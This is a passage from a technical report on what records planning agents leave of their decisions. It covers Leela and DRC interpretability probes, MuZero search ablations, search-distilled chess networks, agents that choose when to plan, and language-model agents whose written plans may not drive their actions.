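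In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did not choose in advance which concepts to look for. They trained replacement layers that split a larger Leela network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistent the features' meanings were. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary neurons. People still have to work out what each feature means.

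Rejected options are harder to recover from a network than from a search. Bush and colleagues' labels describe only what the agent went on to do, so their probes are trained to decode the route it will take. A rejected route may appear for only a few ticks before the network erases it, so an engineer would have to save the activations at every tick to recover it. Even then, the arrows would show the route but not a score for it.

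Cruz selected 609 chess puzzles in which the network's preference was split between two good moves. Patching the square of one option's first move made the other option more likely, and patching its follow-up move often did too. This suggests that some consequences of both options affect the network's choice.

Lin and colleagues can also trace the features that affect any move an engineer asks about. In one position, White's queen could give checkmate at once, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the low probability to features that overestimated a defensive problem involving White's pawn on g2. This comes close to explaining why an agent did not choose an option, but it required a detailed study of a single position.

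Interventions can show more about causation than a log does, because Bush and colleagues changed the plan and saw the action change. Rerunning a search with one number changed gives the same kind of evidence. It is less ambiguous than adding weights to a network's activations, which may disturb other computations, as the tests with random weights suggest.

A high success rate across many levels also doesn't show what caused one past decision. To investigate that decision, an engineer would need to restore the network's exact state, including DRC's memory of earlier steps, and repeat the intervention from that state.

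### Why a trained policy need not plan

None of these studies shows that every policy trained by background planning also plans when acting. The Dyna-Q vacuum cleaner does not plan when it acts, because it only looks up three stored values, which involves no computation that could contain a plan.

A neural network has more room for a plan, but its training may not produce one. According to *World Models* (2026), background planning "amortizes imagination into a parametric policy". A network that has already learned good responses to the situations it meets may gain little from working them out again.

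DRC learned without a world model, so it isn't an example of background planning. Its design suits planning in Sokoban unusually well, because it runs for several ticks before each move and its activations line up with the board. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a more ordinary network without recurrence, but that network also played Sokoban. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

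Leela's network is closer to a policy trained by planning. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Leela's developers train the network to match the visit counts from tree searches in games the program plays against itself. The network also looks ahead in some positions.

But a network trained to imitate a search's choices may not make the same choices. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles where the network had dropped the correct move. The search gave that move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network had failed to reproduce the result it would have been trained to match.

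An engineer would have to repeat the tests on a policy like Dreamer 4's, and probes alone could be especially misleading there. Dreamer 4's transformer learned to predict video before the policy was added, so its activations probably contain information about the future whether or not the policy uses it. The engineer would have to change that information and see whether the action changed.

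## What does planning before each action add, and what record do mixed designs leave?

An agent must search before every decision to leave a search record of each one. Whether a manufacturer will pay for that depends largely on how much the search improves the agent's performance. The improvement is small in many standard tasks once training is over, but very large in chess. Some newer agents plan before only some of their decisions.

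### Switching off MuZero's search

MuZero uses search in three ways. During training, search computes the targets that the network learns to match and chooses the actions that produce new experience. After training, it chooses the agent's actions. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off separately in eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

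| Search computes training targets | Search chooses actions in training | Search chooses actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step ahead only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. An agent that trained with search and then acted on its policy prior alone kept a median of about nine-tenths of the full score. The two exceptions were Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that the agent has to swing upright) and Go, where search at test time helped a lot.

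Searching longer didn't help much either. In a separate test on the seven tasks other than Go, full MuZero beat the same agents without search by 7.4 percentage points. With 625 simulations per action, compared with 10 to 50 in training, the agents scored 4.7 points below full MuZero. Errors in the learned model may explain the fall, but not why search added so little. Even when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with the real simulator, extra simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points.

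They conclude that it may be "computationally prudent" to drop search at test time in many standard tasks. A manufacturer could therefore train a vacuum cleaner with search and sell it with the prior alone, losing little performance but leaving investigators without a record of each decision.

Keeping the search only partly solves the problem, because if the search nearly always picks the action the prior already favoured, its record mostly documents a decision the network made before the first simulation. A small gain in reward doesn't prove that this is happening. The search might often swap one good action for another, or it might change only one action in a thousand but prevent a disaster by doing so.

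### Why other experiments found larger gains

In Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, He and colleagues found that MuZero did substantially better with search than with its prior alone throughout training. They suggest that search had little left to improve in the earlier study because the policies had converged. This is plausible, since a prior that is still learning to match the search lags behind it. But the gap in their own experiments persisted late in training, so the training stage can't be the whole explanation.

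The baseline matters too. He and colleagues' agents without search drew their actions at random from the prior's probabilities, so they sometimes took actions the prior itself ranked low. At a low temperature, MuZero takes such actions less often. In the vacuum cleaner's nine-simulation search, the prior gave docking 60%, while the visit counts at a temperature of 0.25 gave it 94%. The search appears to have made the robot much more decisive. But applying the same temperature directly to the prior gives

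0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.1⁴) = 94%

so the simulations contributed nothing to the change. A fair comparison has to use the same choice rule with and without search.

Even a real gain from search may not come from the simulated steps. In one set of tests, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates with random play. Given enough simulations, search guided by the prior still improved on the prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Much of the gain in Breakout therefore probably came from the value estimates, which a reader can't break down.

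How much planning before each action adds depends most on the task. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style chess program and tested one network with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first 100 searches add about 800 Elo points to Braun's program, enough that it would be expected to score 99% in a match against its network alone. The network is small, with 6.3 million parameters, and chess has far more positions than it could learn responses to. The program also searches with the exact rules of chess, so its simulated moves contain none of the errors found in MuZero's learned model. Without the search, the program would play far worse, so its designer has a strong reason to keep the search that an investigator would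 want to read.

### Comparing planners that trained differently

The agents that Hamrick and colleagues ran without search had still learned from search. Alver and Precup instead compared decision-time planners with background planners that had learned in their own way. This comparison is closer to the choice a designer faces at the start of a project.

The theory covers simple planners that store values in tables. Both planners start from the same policy. The decision-time planner keeps that policy fixed, simulates taking each action and then following the policy, and takes the action with the best simulated result. The background planner keeps improving the policy until no better one exists in the model, so it improves the policy further, as measured in the model, than the decision-time planner does.

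Alver and Precup prove that the background planner does at least as well as the decision-time planner if the model ranks their resulting policies in the same order as the real environment. If the model reverses the order, the decision-time planner does at least as well, because it has followed the misleading model less far. They confirmed this on a small grid with ten hand-made models, whose goal square moved step by step from the wrong place to the right one. The decision-time planner did better with the first five models and worse with the last five.

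With neural networks, the advantage shifted to decision-time planning, which matched or beat background planning. Unlike the decision-time planner, the background planner also updated its lasting value estimates from simulated experience, so mistakes in its model could damage them. Training on simulated experience alone sometimes kept it from reaching the best performance. The decision-time planner also did significantly better on unfamiliar test tasks, where it could plan afresh.

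These results don't contradict the MuZero experiments. A decision-time planner may perform better than a background planner and still lose little when its search is switched off after training. Search also doesn't make up for every gap in training. When Hamrick and colleagues tested Minipacman agents on new mazes, search with the learned model helped only slightly, and scores dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations. Alver and Precup ran all their tests in small grid worlds, which provide little evidence of how the two designs would compare in a robot.

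### Measuring how often the search overrules the prior

An engineer can directly measure whether a search record explains an agent's choices, which rewards alone can't show. For each decision, the agent would log the action its prior would have chosen under the same choice rule, the action it took, and how far the visit counts moved from the prior.

Total variation is a simple measure of that movement:

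D = ½ × the sum over all actions of |share of visits − prior|

D is 0 if the visits match the prior exactly and approaches 1 if they all go to actions to which the prior gave almost no probability. For the vacuum cleaner, the visit shares are 67%, 33% and 0%, and the priors are 60%, 30% and 10%, so D = ½ × (0.07 + 0.03 + 0.10) = 0.10. The search moved a tenth of the probability but left the ranking unchanged, so docking would have ranked first without it.

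Some training programs already compute a similar number. For 70% of its training examples, Braun's program favors positions where the search changed the network's move probabilities most, because the network has the most to learn from them. An inspector with a million saved searches could use the same number to find the ones most worth reading.

The average rate would hide large differences between decisions. In Braun's tests, extra search changed little in positions that were already decided and most in contested ones. The amount of search also matters. In one experiment, Braun let the program vary its search budget. Almost 9% of positions got only an eighth of the usual amount, and the shallow searches gave results close to the network's own prior. A search of 600 visits picked the same best move as one of 10,000 visits in only 72.4% of positions. This compares two searches, so it isn't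 an overrule rate, but it shows that more simulations would have changed many of the choices recorded by the shorter search.

When the search and the prior select the same action, the search may have been too short to overturn a strong prior, whatever it found, or it may have checked the action the prior ranked highest and found nothing wrong. The engineer can tell which by rerunning the search with a worse predicted result for that action. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's model now predicts that the dock has no power. If the robot still docks, the search had no real influence on that choice. If it goes to the bedroom instead, the original record passes the causal test, even though the search did not overrule the prior.

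A search can overrule a good prior for bad reasons, so a high overrule rate isn't a goal in itself. Hamrick and colleagues tried a breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the prior. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search with five simulations tried each action once and picked the one with the highest estimated value. The agent did far worse than it did without search, apparently because its value estimates were least accurate for actions it seldom took.

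### Networks that imitate a search

Hamrick and colleagues' 90.3% agent uses distilled search, in which a network learns to reproduce the results of a search and then acts without searching. The strongest examples are in chess. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a 270-million-parameter network that Google DeepMind trained on positions annotated by the chess engine Stockfish. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

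That figure overstates the network's strength, because ratings depend on the opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports that the same player rated only 2,299 in a tournament against chess programs. *CHSM8* (2026) tested three of DeepMind's networks without search against Stockfish and rated them between 2,403 and 2,584. They are strong players, but a network of this kind hasn't learned everything its teacher's search could find.

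Searchless networks can still leave a partial record of each decision. DeepMind's player computes a value for every legal move and plays the best one, so an engineer can save the full list of moves with their scores. But the list doesn't include the opponent's replies. If the network chooses a queen sacrifice, a reader can see that it scored higher than the other moves, but not which continuation was supposed to justify it.

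Running the teacher's search on the same position wouldn't reliably fill this gap, because the network may choose a different move, as Leela's did in the puzzles where it dropped the correct one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* gives two reasons to expect such differences in a network trained on Leela's searches. First, visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that won't search. Second, the training games came from a player that searched, so the weaker network, playing without search, reaches positions that were rare in those games. When the network failed a chess puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. An investigator could often see from its move probabilities that the decision was close, but not why it went wrong.

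A search can also use a distilled network. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network, distilled from Leela, that chooses moves without searching a tree. When the researchers used it inside Leela's full search, the combined program finished ahead of Stockfish and other engines in several elite tournaments. Whoever runs such a network can therefore decide after training whether its moves come with a search record.

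### Agents that choose when to plan

Other agents plan only at some decisions. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a small network, the meta-policy, to choose between a reactive policy and a planner that searches a short, medium or long distance ahead. The reactive policy combines the outputs of four networks. The meta-policy takes as input the uncertainty of that combined output, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice.

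On five tasks, including a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated robot arm, this agent reached its goals faster than any agent that always reacted or always planned the same distance ahead. It chose to react in 20% to 77% of its decisions, depending on the task. The share of actions without a plan is lower, because the agent carries out each plan to the end before deciding again. In the box-pushing puzzle, for example, 44% of decisions were reactive, but if each plan covered ten moves, about 7% of moves would lack a plan.

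The record of planned moves varies in quality because the agent doesn't check its surroundings between them. The tenth move in a plan rests on a prediction made before the first. This was fairly safe in these experiments because the planner had a perfect model. A vacuum cleaner that worked this way could follow its plan into a chair that someone had just moved, and its log would correctly show that it had expected an empty floor.

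Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, studied games that don't wait for the player, such as real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. Their agent decides how long to search, from one to four frames. During a four-frame search, the policy network alone chooses the first three actions, and the search chooses only the fourth. The search tree also contains predictions about the first three, because the search simulates them, so an investigator could easily assume that the search chose them.

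The amount of search also varies with the situation. In Tetris, the agent searched longest on crowded boards, where a mistake has serious consequences. In Pac-Man, it had time to search for only one frame when a ghost was close, so it left the least detailed record at some of the most dangerous moments.

A log for either agent needs an extra entry at every decision, recording whether the agent planned, for how long, and the input to the network that made this choice. Without this entry, a reader can't tell a decision made without planning from one whose record was lost.

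### Plans written in words

Language-model agents can write their plans as text, which is far easier to read than a tree of latent states. In *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025), an agent can write a new plan before any action or continue with its old one. The researchers first tested fixed planning schedules in Crafter, a simple Minecraft-like survival game, and in a search through a partly hidden network of points. Agents did better when they planned at some intermediate frequency than when they planned at every step or never. Replanning too often made the agent unstable, for example by making it switch back and forth between goals.

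Each plan stays in the agent's input until a new one replaces it, so every action after the first plan has a plan that may have influenced it. But that plan may be out of date, and it lists the intended steps but not necessarily the rejected options. A log should give each plan's age along with its text.

Paglieri and colleagues also tested whether plans affect actions by giving trained agents plans written by people. Agents that had gone through reinforcement learning followed these plans and achieved more than they could alone, including collecting a diamond. Agents that had only learned to imitate example games could not be steered effectively this way. An agent could therefore write a sensible plan without acting on it.

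Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, built an agent for mathematics, science and web research that decides at each turn whether to make a plan, continue one or act directly. Its plans list proposed actions and the state it predicts after each, two of the things an investigator most wants to know. After reinforcement learning, the plans extended 22.8% further ahead, while the agent planned only 2 percentage points more often.

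The larger version learned this format from plans written after the fact. Another language model read complete records of a different agent's work, including what happened later, and wrote the plans that seemed to lie behind each step, so these plans had not guided any actions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. This may have made the new agent's plans useful, but neither reward measures whether an action follows from its plan. To test that, an engineer would have to edit a prediction in a plan and see whether the next action changes.

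An agent given a world model may not use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes a test in which an agent can choose whether to simulate an action before taking it. According to *Tycho* (2026), agents with such simulators may rarely run them, misuse the results, or do worse when forced to simulate. Tycho, an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, comes with measurements that separate these cases. They track whether the agent ran its model before acting, whether the model's predictions matched what happened, whether it produced a recommendation, and whether the agent followed that recommendation exactly. These measurements are the language-agent counterpart of logging how often a search overrules the prior.

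### How time and computing costs affect the record

In Muppidi and colleagues' games, one pass through the policy network takes about 2 milliseconds, while a search with 32 simulations takes a whole frame, about 111 milliseconds, on a powerful graphics processor. *DIRECT* (2026) notes that delays also add up when a robot calls a planner repeatedly during one task.

Running several simulations on the same tree at once saves time but can weaken the choice of move, because each simulation starts without the results of those still running. With 1,000 simulations per move, Braun ran 16 at a time and finished matches about eleven times faster, with an estimated loss of 45 Elo points. With 100 simulations per move, the estimated loss was about 235 points.

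Designers usually set this trade-off by hand. Wang points out in *Dynamic Thinker* that the training objectives of decision-time planners typically ignore the time and computing that planning uses. Once training penalizes that use, the agent may stop planning. When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, their agent reacted more often, even in some situations where the reactive policy acted poorly. They also ran a version in which the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions. As the policy improved, the agent planned less often, and by the end of training it only reacted. An investigator would then have many plans from early training but none for decisions made after the agent stopped planning.

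Planning before acting is more useful where a mistake can't be undone, as in the box-pushing puzzle. The agent that always reacted averaged a total of 133 time units, compared with 45 for the agent that always made medium-length plans and 24 for the one that chose when to plan.
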